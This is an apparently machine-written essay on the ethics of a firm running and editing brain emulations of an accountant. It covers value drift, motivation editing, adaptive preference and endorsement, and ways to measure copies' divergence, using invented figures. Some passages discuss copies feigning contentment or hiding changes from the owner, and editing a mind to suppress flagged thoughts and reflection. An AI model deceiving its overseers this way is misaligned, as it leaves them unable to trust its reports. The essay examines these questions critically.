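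A better estimate comes from how much one person changes. Suppose a firm copied many people twice and measured a trait without error. If each copy's score after some years correlated at 0.8 with the score at the scan, and the two copies' later changes had nothing to do with each other, the siblings would correlate with each other at

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Siblings would therefore grow apart faster than either grew away from Ana as she was on Friday. The Ana who went home would keep changing too, so the same calculation applies to her and any one copy. If both siblings spent those years under the same manager, their changes wouldn't be independent, and they would stay more alike than calculated.

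### After a week, a year and ten years

After a week of subjective time, the copy's values should be almost the same as Ana's. Its trust in the firm could already be lower, since a few rounds with a minimum were enough to make some students less trusting. It might also be working less carefully. The animal experiments suggest that severe, inescapable pain could make it passive within a day. All of this could happen without any change in what the copy cares about, so the firm would be wrong to infer from its sullenness that its values had changed.

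The best comparisons for the copy after a year are the migrants and the men in the Amsterdam jail. The copy might put more weight on security and less on getting ahead, though some of that change could fade as it got used to the place. It would probably still answer a questionnaire much as Ana does. But the migrants had moved by choice, most of them presumably with relatives or friends, and all of them could eat, sleep and go for a walk. No study covers a year in which someone loses their family, body and legal standing at once and can't be sure of the date.

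The ten-year evidence suggests that the copy would still be recognisably Ana, and quite possibly more like her than an identical twin would be. The averages are compatible with large changes in individuals, though, and loyalty to one employer is much narrower than a personality trait. People also stay the same partly because they keep choosing jobs, friends and partners that suit them. An owner who makes those choices removes one source of Ana's stability, so the published correlations may overstate how stable her copy would be. But ten years of the same ledgers might give the copy very little reason to change. The studies can't show which effect would be larger.

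A copy running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten years in less than four days, so longer studies matter too. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77* (Harris et al., 2016), one of the longest studies of personality, compared scores for 174 Scots taken 63 years apart and found hardly any relationship between them. This may be partly because teachers rated the participants at 14, while the participants rated themselves at 77. The copy would live through 63 years in about 23 days, but without growing up or growing old.

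## Rewritten motivation and whether the resulting wants are the copy's own

The firm might not have to wait ten years for Ana's copy to stop minding the ledgers. It could try to alter the emulation so that the copy enjoys them right away. Nobody has edited an emulation, but doctors have been changing what people want for decades, mostly as a side effect of treating something else.

### Patients whose wants changed

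Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine and make it easier to move. They also give some patients a new and damaging appetite for gambling, shopping, sex or food. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of the DOMINION study, which covered 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. Of these patients, 13.6% had at least one impulse control disorder: 5.7% shopped compulsively, 5.0% had a gambling problem, 4.3% binged on food and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the rest.

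According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the study it covers was supported by a drug manufacturer, and the researchers chose patients at random from scheduled appointments. They interviewed each patient only once, so they couldn't show that the drug came before the gambling. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who started without a disorder, an estimated 51.5% of dopamine agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of people who never took an agonist. The 12.4% figure is very uncertain because few patients had never taken one. But higher doses and longer use were both associated with more disorders, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking the agonist.

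These rates don't separate patients who were desperate to stop gambling from patients who thought they were having a wonderful time, but case reports give more detail on this. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutchman, Mr. B., who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, and the stimulation reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild. About six months after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio. He had never cared much about music and had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades, but he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years.

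Mr. B. was delighted with the change and called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. But whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites. The report suggests that the electrodes may have changed his taste directly, or made him more confident and so drawn to songs in which he could imagine himself as the hero.

Another patient's new wants were dangerous. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with Parkinson's whose doctors switched on two further contacts on his implant to treat his remaining movement problems. They saw no immediate change in his mental state. A week after he left hospital, his family reported that he was irritable and preoccupied with gambling. He refused to return to have the device adjusted, and the police eventually stopped him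 for dangerous driving. By then he was manic, and he threatened to kill his wife. When the doctors turned the device off, his movement problems returned at once, but the mania continued.

Switching off whatever changed a copy's wants sometimes restores the old ones immediately, sometimes gradually and sometimes not at all. An owner who saved the copy's state before the edit could always get the unedited copy back, but only by resetting it to that state.

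### How common the changes are

Striking cases of personality change after deep brain stimulation get written up, and philosophers then cite them repeatedly. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that the treatment changes personality, identity or the sense of self. They concluded that the claim had become "an unchallenged narrative" in ethics with little science behind it. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, reported that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link, and that the eight studies that investigated it had no control groups.

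Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes are fairly rare but think they matter when they happen. They also doubt that the trials Gilbert's team wants could show whether the current itself alters personality. Suppose a patient is calm and outgoing when the device is on, and anxious and withdrawn when it is off. The current may have changed his personality directly, or he may be more outgoing because he is no longer ill. To tell which, researchers would need a second group of patients who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find, because people usually get the electrodes only after all other treatments have failed.

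The firm that owns Ana's copies could avoid this problem by editing one copy and leaving another alone. Since neither was ill, recovery couldn't explain a difference between them. We therefore can't learn from the clinical studies how often an edit would change a copy's wants, but a firm willing to experiment could find out quickly.

### What an owner could do with this

The doctors in these cases were trying to treat stiffness and obsessions, but some patients became gamblers and one became a Johnny Cash fan. Nobody knows how to give someone a taste for country music on purpose, let alone for processing invoices. The agonists seem to increase people's appetite for rewards in general, and a patient's circumstances and temperament presumably help determine whether he starts gambling or overeating. If the firm gave Ana's copy the digital equivalent of such a drug, the copy might become obsessed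 with the ledgers, or with the free evenings it gets for finishing them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses how an emulation's motives could be edited. Methods that require understanding a mind's program in detail won't work on emulations, because people could run one without that understanding. An owner could instead start with a person whose motives were already acceptable and adjust them with digital versions of psychoactive drugs. Existing drugs have only a limited effect on motivation, but Bostrom expects emulations to make it much easier to develop better ones, since experimenters could run controlled trials and reach every part of the brain directly. He also thinks that moral objections could slow this work or give less scrupulous teams the lead.

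An owner might not need to understand an edit to find one that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random edit in 10,000 gives Ana's copy a lasting taste for ledgers and does no harm, and that a copy costs $10 an hour to run. Trying an edit for an eight-hour day would cost $80, so the firm would spend $800,000 on average to find a good one. Spread over 200 copies working as auditors 250 days a year, the search would cost $16 per copy per working day in the first year and nothing afterwards.

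It would be harder to know that the edit was good. Suppose another 100 edits in every 10,000 make the copy love ledgers but also make it careless, and the firm's tests catch 95 of these. Five careless edits then pass along with the good one, so an edit that passes has only a one in six chance of being harmless. A second, independent test of equal accuracy would raise the chance to 80%. But more tests on the first day wouldn't catch damage that takes time to appear. The manic patient seemed fine when he left hospital, so a firm that tested for one day would have approved him.

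Damage seems likely because brains use the same machinery for many purposes. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider developing an emulation with a disabled pain centre to limit its suffering. They expect this to impair its ability to function, which would be bad for the emulation and for anyone who wanted it to be useful. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. An accountant's worry may similarly alert her to problems. If the firm damped whatever makes the copy anxious about its children, the copy might also stop feeling uneasy about a suspicious payment, and that unease may be a large part of what makes Ana a good auditor.

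Bradley and Saad also point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. In most of the firm's tests, an edit that stopped the copy from mentioning the children would look the same as one that stopped it from missing them. The first edit would probably also be easier to find, because there are presumably more ways to stop the copy from complaining than to remove the reason for the complaint.

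### Wants that fit what is available

Suppose the firm finds a good edit anyway. The edited copy enjoys auditing all day, never asks to call home, and says, when asked, that this is the best job it has ever had. The firm can predict the copy's behavior from its contentment. Philosophers have long asked whether contentment makes an arrangement acceptable when people are content with very little, and the same question applies to the copy.

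Jon Elster gave the problem its usual form in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. An adaptive preference is a want that someone forms because better options are closed to them. In Elster's account, the person isn't aware of this happening. He uses a separate term, character planning, for when someone realises he can't have a thing and deliberately trains himself not to want it, as a Stoic might. He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. A man who has adapted to village life will want the city again once he can move there, but a man who has tried both and prefers the village will stay.

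A copy of Ana that hasn't been edited could easily form adaptive preferences. After a year without a call home, it might decide that calls only upset everyone. The firm could test this by offering a real call. If the copy's old longing came back within the hour, its indifference had depended on having no choice. The edited copy would decline the call and return to its invoices. By Elster's test, its preference isn't adaptive, even though the firm interfered with it far more. The test detects suppressed wants, so it misses this case, where the edit removed the want entirely.

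Martha Nussbaum's approach does better here because it doesn't depend on how a want came about. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Only men could move up to skilled work, and they earned more, but Jayamma seems to have accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction can't be the only measure of a person's well-being. She proposes a list of things everybody should be able to do, such as stay healthy, form attachments, move about freely and have some control over their surroundings. People may choose not to use these abilities, as when someone who has access to food fasts for religious reasons.

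On this view, the firm owes the edited copy a telephone even if the copy never uses it. But the ability to form attachments is worth little to a copy if the firm has removed its desire for them. Nussbaum's list also assumes a human body and lifespan, so somebody would have to decide what "health" means for an emulation that the firm restarts every morning.

Critics object that the idea of adaptive preferences gives people an excuse to ignore what others say about their own lives. Uma Narayan, in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), discusses secluded Muslim women in Old Delhi who veil in public. The women complained about the discomfort and the restrictions, but they also valued the standing that veiling gave them, and had plainly thought about the trade-off. Outsiders tend to see such women as prisoners or dupes. Elizabeth Barnes makes a related point in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009).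 When disabled people say their lives are good, others often reply that they have merely adapted, and then nothing a disabled person says could count as evidence against that reply.

The objection has some force when applied to copies. An outsider who treats every contented copy as damaged and every miserable copy as truthful has made up his mind before asking. An owner could also reverse the argument and dismiss a copy's wish to go home as a leftover from a life it never led. But Narayan and Barnes are defending people whose views developed through their own experience and thought. The edited copy did not come to prefer the ledgers to the children by weighing one against the other. There is also a record of the edit, so an outsider wouldn't have to infer interference from his dislike of what the copy says.

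### Endorsing one's own wants

A better test might be what the copy thinks of its wants. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. He compares two addicts who both want and take the drug. One hates his craving and wishes he would act on a different desire, so when he takes the drug he acts against his own will. The other is glad to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded. For Frankfurt, the craving belongs to the willing addict in a way that it doesn't belong to the unwilling one.

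This fits the clinical cases quite well. A Parkinson's patient who hands his bank card to his wife so that he can't gamble is like the unwilling addict, and Mr. B. is like the willing one, at least while his stimulator's battery lasts. Pugh and colleagues discuss a study by Sanneke de Haan and others of people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder with electrodes in the same part of the brain. Some felt they had become more themselves, while others experienced particular new behaviours as alien. Even those who disliked their new behaviour didn't think their fundamental values had changed, so they could still judge it by the standards they had before.

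If an edit also changed the standards by which a copy judges its wants, the copy's approval of those wants would not show that they were its own. Alfred Mele describes such a case in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented but works shorter hours, because after years of careful reflection she values many other things more. Their dean wants more publications, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann and brainwashers secretly give Beth the same values, erasing any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann, and when she examines her new values she approves of them completely.

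Beth passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Ann does. Mele thinks Beth's new values still aren't autonomously hers, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise what she cared about. Ann's values came from her own choices and reflection. If Mele is right, an observer can't tell whether someone's wants are their own by inspecting their mind at one moment, and has to know how those wants arose.

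Frankfurt disagreed. He held that someone with a manipulated character who wholeheartedly identifies with it is responsible for what he does, since circumstances that nobody chose shape everyone's character. This is a serious reply. Ana didn't choose her love of order. She may have inherited it or picked it up from a strict mother, and we don't conclude that it belongs to her mother.

But Ana's mother couldn't bypass her. Ana heard the advice, resisted some of it, tried it out, and kept what suited her. She also had no settled adult values for her mother to erase. The edited copy had both settled values and the ability to judge new ones, and the firm made use of neither. Mele's view is therefore more convincing for a copy than Frankfurt's, though it awkwardly implies that two copies could be alike in every respect while only one has wants of its own. If the firm had picked someone who already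 loved ledgers, as an owner selecting for docility would, that person's copy might be exactly like the edited one.

Emma, an imaginary emulation in Bradley and Saad's paper, shows how an editor could directly engineer a copy's endorsement of its wants. Her makers automatically adjust her whenever an overseer flags a bad pattern of thought, linking unwanted thoughts to stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. They also give her a learning history that makes her hold her values deeply and feel they are authentic, and a strong aversion to reflecting on those values. If asked, Emma would say she endorsed her wants, but mainly because of her makers' thorough editing.

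A copy's endorsement of its new wants is therefore weaker evidence that they are its own when the editor is more skilled. With crude methods like today's, endorsement is useful evidence because many patients keep enough of their old standards to recognise a new want as alien. It can still mislead, as it did with the manic patient, whose judgement changed along with everything else. With precise methods, it is very weak evidence unless the copy can also hear objections, think them over for as long as it likes, and change its mind.

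### People made to serve

Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the wants are the copy's own in this demanding sense, as long as the copy has them and the firm satisfies them. As Bradley and Saad explain, the philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes a person to any specification, and argues that it is permissible to order one who wants above all to serve us. Such a person would do our laundry as eagerly as other people pursue their own ambitions. The machine wouldn't have overridden anyone's earlier wants, and the servant couldn't complain that it might have been a violinist, because ordering a violinist would have produced a different person.

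Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) describes Sun Probe, a conscious instrument built to want to plunge into the sun and send back what it learns. Sun Probe knows who gave it this want and is overjoyed to have it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if its mission were trivial enough, a being that gladly died for it would lack self-respect, and that making such a being would be wrong. They also think a being with our moral standing should be free to examine the values it started with and find others.

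The objection about self-respect doesn't condemn a taste for dull work. Plenty of people love stamps or railway timetables without lacking self-respect, and a copy that loved ledgers could be like them. It would lack self-respect if it also agreed that saving the firm a few dollars in electricity was a good enough reason to end it. The firm has an interest in both attitudes, but it could use the comparison with stamp collectors to defend only the first.

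Petersen might answer that the copy is entitled to care less about its own life than about the firm's electricity bill. He might add that people who call its priorities wrong are judging by their own, which evolution gave them for no better reason than the makers had for choosing the copy's. Schwitzgebel and Garza can reply that self-respect is more than a matter of taste. If the copy matters as much as a person does, it is mistaken to value its life at a few dollars, and its makers designed it to make that mistake.

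Bradley and Saad doubt that Petersen's defence would help Emma's makers even if it were sound. Her makers have to train her over a very long period because they can't specify her values at the start, and during that time versions of her have other wants, including a wish to leave the laboratory. Her consent couldn't justify the process either, because they would need it before the process that produces it, and they deceive her too much for it to be informed. Bradley and Saad also think that people should demand stronger evidence of consent to something that would normally harm a person and mainly benefits others, just as doctors are more careful with someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than with someone who needs a routine operation.

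Emma's makers build her by averaging the brains of thousands of volunteers, and at first she is too incoherent to want much. Ana's copy is even further from Petersen's case. Before the edit, there was already a complete person who loved two particular children, and the edit was designed to remove that love.

The firm could respond by editing the saved state on Sunday night, rather than altering a running copy, and starting copies only from the edited version. No copy would be running during the edit, and Ana would still be at home, loving her children as much as ever. The firm could then claim that it had made a new person who happens to know tax law, much as the Person-o-matic would.

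This argument is stronger than it first appears, particularly for anyone who thinks that every copy is a new person. On that view, the edited copy never lost a love for the children, because it never had one, but it still remembers loving them. It can recall the night its daughter was born and how nothing else seemed to matter then, yet it now feels nothing about her. Some people would be horrified to notice this in themselves, and the firm would probably have to edit out the horror too. It could remove the memories instead, but each further deletion risks damaging the accountant it is paying for. Petersen's servant doesn't raise this problem, because it has no memories of earlier attachments.

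The claim that nobody lost anything is also weaker if Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters in survival. In that case, Ana had nearly as much reason on Friday to care about the copy as about herself the following week, so she had reason to care what the firm removed from it. She agreed to a scan, but unless she also agreed to the edit, the firm used her mind to make someone she would very likely have refused to become.

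### Asking the unedited copy

If a state was saved before the edit, an outsider could use it to start a copy that still has the old wants. The outsider could show this copy how its edited sibling lives, let the two talk, and ask what it thinks of the edit. One proposal is that the unedited copy should decide whether the edit was acceptable.

Doctors can do something similar with a brain stimulator, because they can turn it down. *On/Off Discrepancies in medical decision making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes using this reversibility to strengthen patients' autonomy. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes such a case in the Netherlands, a 62-year-old man whose stimulator treated his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. When the doctors adjusted the current, his judgement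 returned but his physical symptoms became much worse. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a body that hardly worked, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. The doctors asked him while his mind was clear, and he chose the hospital.

Few people would have predicted his answer, which is a good reason to ask. It also shows that the person without the intervention doesn't always reject it. An unedited copy of Ana might accept an edit too. If it will never see its children again, it might prefer not to miss them, just as some grieving people would take a pill to stop grieving. That would be close to Elster's character planning, because the copy would knowingly choose the change.

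However, the firm could get this answer by making the alternative unbearable. A copy that could call home every evening might refuse the same edit. If the firm has ruled out that better option and the copy consents, its consent is itself an adaptive preference. The Dutch patient also chose between two bad alternatives, but his disease had created them, and his doctors would have offered him a better one if they could. The unedited copy's agreement is good evidence only if the firm has first offered whatever else it could reasonably provide.

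Suppose the unedited copy is appalled to see its edited sibling happily processing invoices, and demands that the firm undo the edit. The sibling replies that it is happy, that it doesn't want to start missing two children it can't see, and that nobody asked what it wanted. This is a reasonable objection, because the unedited copy has no more obvious authority over its sibling than Ana's signature on Friday gave her over her copies. Restoring the sibling's old wants by force would be another edit, this time over its objection.

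The old wants aren't automatically better either, just because they came first. Without stimulation Mr. B. had extremely severe obsessions, and it would be absurd to let him decide, each time the battery failed, whether Mr. B. II should keep his CDs. Several of de Haan's patients thought that their real selves had appeared only after treatment. Ana's case is different because nothing was wrong with her. Doctors treated Mr. B. at his request and for his own benefit, whereas the firm changed the copy to get the accounts done.

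The unedited copy is the right one to ask whether it should be edited, because it stands to lose its wants. The edited copy should have the main say in what happens to it afterwards, because it has to live with the result. The firm therefore can't defend the edit by citing the edited copy's happiness, since that copy wasn't the one with an edit to refuse. A critic who is appalled by the edit also can't use the unedited copy's horror to justify taking the edited copy's happiness away.

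If the firm edits the saved state before starting any copy, there is no running copy to ask. The firm could still start an unedited copy from the original state and ask that one. For at least the first few minutes, its answer would be nearly perfect evidence of what the edited copy would have said before the edit. It couldn't consent on the edited copy's behalf, but if it said no, the firm could hardly claim not to have known of the objection.

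Dividing the questions this way gives firms an unwelcome incentive to edit without asking, because a firm that does so ends up with contented workers whom nobody may change back. Any penalty would therefore have to fall on the firm and not on the copies, for example by forbidding it to start more copies from the edited state and by giving those already running time and contact with outsiders to reconsider what they want. Some of them might still choose the ledgers. A copy that stayed after a few years of hearing other views and being free to leave would have a much better claim that the choice was its own, although it would still be choosing with an editor's values.

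## How a copy's divergence from its original could be measured

Suppose a copy of Ana has audited for the firm for three months, and a researcher wants to know how far the copy's wants have moved from Ana's, and why. Asking both the same questions and counting the differences would exaggerate how much the copy has changed, because Ana's own answers sometimes differ when she is asked the same question twice.

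For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 Americans the same 177 survey questions twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their own answers about 81% of the time on average, but some were much more consistent than others, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. The researcher therefore has to measure Ana's own consistency rather than use the average.

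### Ana, a free copy and an owned copy

Before the scan, Ana answers 200 questions about what she wants, what she approves of and what she would choose. After the scan, she lives as usual for three months.

One copy spends three months of subjective time in good conditions, with a comfortable virtual home, calls with Ana and the children, and work it can turn down. This copy also has an owner, but the owner has promised to do what it asks. A second copy from the same scan spends the same three months auditing for the firm. Then Ana and both copies answer the questions again. Both copies remember answering them the first time, because Ana did so before the scan.

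The results here are invented.

| Who answers after three months | Friday's answers repeated | Further loss | Where the loss comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20 points | Inconsistency, and three months of her own life |
| The free copy | 76% | 4 points | Faults in the emulation, and ordinary drift in a copy's life |
| The owned copy | 60% | 16 points | The life the owner sets |

Without Ana's retest, the researcher would blame copying for all 24 points the free copy loses. Without the free copy, she would blame the firm for 20 points instead of 16.

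The four points still combine the effects of two causes. To separate them, she could question another copy in its first hour, before it has had time to drift, and compare its answers with Ana's from Friday evening. Any difference would come from the emulation or from the shock of waking up as a copy.

### What the subtraction assumes

The 16-point difference can be attributed to the firm only if the two copies differ solely in how their owners treat them. They must come from the same scan, run the same software and have lived the same number of subjective days. Even then, the difference reflects the combined effect of everything the firm does, including the long hours and the lack of phone calls home. To find out how much the calls matter, the researcher would need another group of copies that work for the firm but can phone home.

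The owned copy might also be exhausted and answer at random, which would lower its score without any change in what it wants. A researcher can check this by starting two copies from its current saved state and asking each the questions once, in slightly different conversations. If their answers match as often as those of two copies made from the free copy, carelessness doesn't explain the lower score.

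Ana's 80% reflects real changes in what she wants as well as inconsistency in her answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) makes this point about human retests in general. If Ana's marriage broke up during the three months, her score might fall to 70%, and the free copy would appear to match Ana better than she matches herself.

The subtraction also assumes that the emulation's faults and the firm's treatment have separate effects. Suppose the emulation lacks some of the chemistry that helps Ana recover from a bad day. The free copy has few bad days, so the fault has little effect. The owned copy has one bad day after another, and the researcher blames the firm for the whole decline, although Ana might have coped with the same treatment. The only direct check would be to have Ana live under the firm's rules for three months, but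 she would probably quit.

Some mismatches reflect different circumstances rather than different values. When asked whether they expect to be home tonight, Ana says yes and both copies say no. The researcher should therefore score self-referring wants, bodily wants and impersonal wants separately. The researcher should also record the size of each change, because otherwise a move from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale would count the same as a move from 1 to 7.

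### How many questions and how many copies

If the answers are independent of each other, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the scores and *n* is the number of questions. With 200 questions, the owner's effect is 16 points give or take 9, so it is probably real. The gap between Ana and the free copy is 4 points give or take 8, so it could easily be zero.

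Reducing that second margin to 2 points would take about 3,300 questions. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), respondents needed about two hours to answer their first 500. At that pace Ana would need more than 13 hours to answer all the questions, and she would have to answer them twice. Even 3,300 questions might not be enough if many are near duplicates, because twenty questions about overtime mostly measure one attitude.

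Asking more questions also can't show whether one copy had an unlucky three months. Suppose the scores of sibling copies under the same conditions have a standard deviation of 6 points. With one copy in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 17 points, so even the 16-point effect could be due to chance. With twenty copies in each group, the margin falls below 4 points.

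The firm can start as many copies as it likes, but there is only one Ana to compare them with, and she lives those three months only once. If her score varies as much as a copy's, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of at least 12 points, however many free copies the researcher adds. The researcher can reduce that margin only by studying more originals. If the gap between a person and the average of her free copies also has a standard deviation of 6 points, about 35 people would bring the margin down to 2. The trial could therefore measure the firm's effect on copies of Ana in particular, but the effect of emulation only as an average across many people.

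### Simulations of real people

Nobody can run this trial yet. The closest existing practice is to give a language model information about a real person and score its predictions against that person's answers. Like the chatbot trained on Ana's emails, these systems predict answers and are not emulations. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) question whether "digital twins", the usual name for these systems, is appropriate. A simulation of Ana can help the researcher decide how to score a copy, but it isn't evidence of what a copy would want.

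Park and colleagues introduced scoring a simulation against how consistently the person repeats their own answers. They gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant and had it answer a survey as that person. The model matched 69% of the person's answers, which is about 85% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. Toubia and colleagues built simulations from people's answers to over 500 questions and got a similar ratio.

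Those ratios are high, but they don't show how well simulations given much less information would do. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using 19 new studies with people from the Toubia panel. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a Dutch panel in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, predicting people's answers in 2023 from their earlier answers. "Closeness" in the table gives partial credit for near misses, so those scores can't be compared with exact-match scores.

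| Test | People | Simulation's score | Score to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2024 version | 1,052 | 69% exact matches | 81% for people's own retest |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 72% closeness | 82% for people's own retest |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | 75% closeness | 73% with no personal information, 63% for random answers |
| Jia and colleagues | 500 | 54% exact matches | 48% with no personal information |

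In the Peng study, giving the simulations over 500 answers from each person improved closeness by less than two points. The simulations were also poor at predicting which people would score higher than others, with an average correlation of 0.20 between simulations and people. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reported a similar closeness score, 79%, for 500 members of a German panel, but its best correlation was 0.59. Simulations with similar closeness scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they tell people apart.

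Ana's trial has the same problem, since a stranger would match many of her answers just by being fairly typical. If other accountants with children match 50% of them, Ana's own 80% is 30 points above a stranger's score. The free copy keeps 26 of those points and the owned copy keeps 10. Although it scores 60%, the owned copy would have kept only a third of what distinguishes Ana from other accountants with children. If strangers matched 40%, it would have kept half. The researcher therefore needs answers from strangers as well as from Ana.

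Newer simulations capture more of what distinguishes one person from another. In a revised version of their study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, and gave it survey answers as well as interviews. These simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64% of the time. People agreed with their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

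If the firm used such a simulation in place of Ana's retest, a simulation built on Friday would miss anything that has happened to her since. These systems also predict change poorly. According to 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese press report on a test with 54 people, the best model predicted 69% of their answers about new situations, while people repeated 86% of their own answers after two weeks. On health care, one model was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change. Even group averages can be far off. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that simulated respondents missed the results of real polls by 12 percentage points on average.

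### Answers the owner will read

An owned copy has more reason to lie about what it wants than a person in an ordinary survey, because the firm can reward it, hurt it or end it. It may falsely claim to enjoy processing invoices, which would make it look more changed than it is. If the firm wants to show that the work has done no harm, the copy could instead hide changes by repeating the answers it remembers from an earlier survey.

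Suppose 99% of contented copies tell the firm that they are content, and so do 90% of discontented ones. If a researcher starts out thinking that a copy is equally likely to be content or discontented, hearing it say "I'm content" raises the probability that it is content only from 50% to 52%. A complaint is much better evidence. Only 1% of contented copies complain, compared with 10% of discontented ones, so a copy that complains is 91% likely to be discontented. This applies only if copies are penalized for complaining. A contented copy might complain if it expects to get a free evening for doing so.

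#### An independent questioner

If someone other than the firm asked the questions, and only 30% of the discontented copies still claimed to be content, a copy's claim to be content would raise the chance that it is content to 77%. The questioner would have to choose the copies herself, because if even one discontented copy in ten gives the answer the firm wants, a firm that tries fifty has a better than 99% chance of finding one to put forward. She should also start the chosen copy from a saved state on her own computer and never send it back, so that the firm can't punish it for what it says.

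The copy can't check any of this, just as LoadBear couldn't be sure he was talking to the Government of Canada. Publishing only averages also doesn't protect copies as it protects employees. A manager can't tell who complained in an anonymous survey of 200 people, but if 200 copies started from the same state that morning and 70% of them want to leave, he knows quite well what each of them is likely to think.

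#### Choices with real costs

The researcher could ask the copy to give up a free evening to record a story for the children, rather than ask whether it still cares about them. A copy that only wants to sound like a good mother would be less likely to do it.

Research on simulations gives some reason to prefer such choices to questionnaires. Park and colleagues had their participants play five games for real money. Interviews and surveys helped the simulations predict what people said in other surveys, but not how they played. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions of people's choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about as much as guessing the average choice for everyone, which was off by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

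People's own earlier choices differed from their later ones by 0.21, so a researcher couldn't learn much about one copy from a few games. Giving up an evening also means different things to different copies. The free copy has every evening to itself, while the owned copy may have one a month. If the owned copy refuses to give it up, it may love the children as much as ever but be desperately tired. The researcher would have to give both copies the same number of evenings before comparing what they do with them.

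#### Offers to leave or stop

She could also offer each copy a place on another host's computer, or a pause with its state saved, and count how many accept. This is a better test than asking whether they like the job, but their choice also depends on the alternatives. A copy might stay because it doesn't trust the new host, or because it thinks a pause will never end. It might leave because it misses its children, even though it has no complaint about the work. If it knows that the firm tests copies' loyalty, it may think the offer is a test and refuse.

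The researcher also has to honor the offer. If they reset every copy that accepts, later copies that learn of this will have good reason to refuse.

#### The same saved state, asked in different ways

The most informative method, which nobody can use on a human being, is to start several copies from the owned copy's state at the end of the three months. Some answer the questions in front of the firm's manager, others answer in private on the researcher's computer, and a third group spends a month in good conditions before answering. Because all the copies start with the same history, the researcher can compare the effect of the manager's presence with the effect of a month in good conditions.

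| Condition | Friday's answers repeated | Gain | What the gain suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the manager | 60% | | |
| In private | 68% | 8 points | The copy was answering to please the firm |
| In private, after a month in good conditions | 73% | 5 points | Some of the change wears off |
| The free copy, at the same subjective age | 76% | 3 points | The remaining gap may be lasting change |

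In these invented results, half of the 16 points attributed to the owner's treatment do not reflect a change in what the copy wants. Only three points may be lasting, and the researcher would again need many copies to be sure of a gap that small.

Copies may also be dishonest in private. A copy that hopes the researcher will rescue it has a reason to exaggerate its misery, just as it had a reason to hide it from the manager. Comparing the answers shows how much the audience affects them, but not which ones are true. The researcher can learn more by combining the methods. If the copies that complain in private also give up something they value in order to leave, their complaints are probably sincere.

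### What the trial would do to the copies

Twenty owned copies working for three months each would live, between them, five subjective years in conditions that the researcher suspects are harmful. She could avoid creating them by studying copies that the firm already runs. If the firm gives her the saved state those copies started from, she only has to start the free copies from it, and the two groups still begin exactly alike. Firms with something to hide would presumably refuse, so the trial would probably underestimate how badly owners treat their copies.

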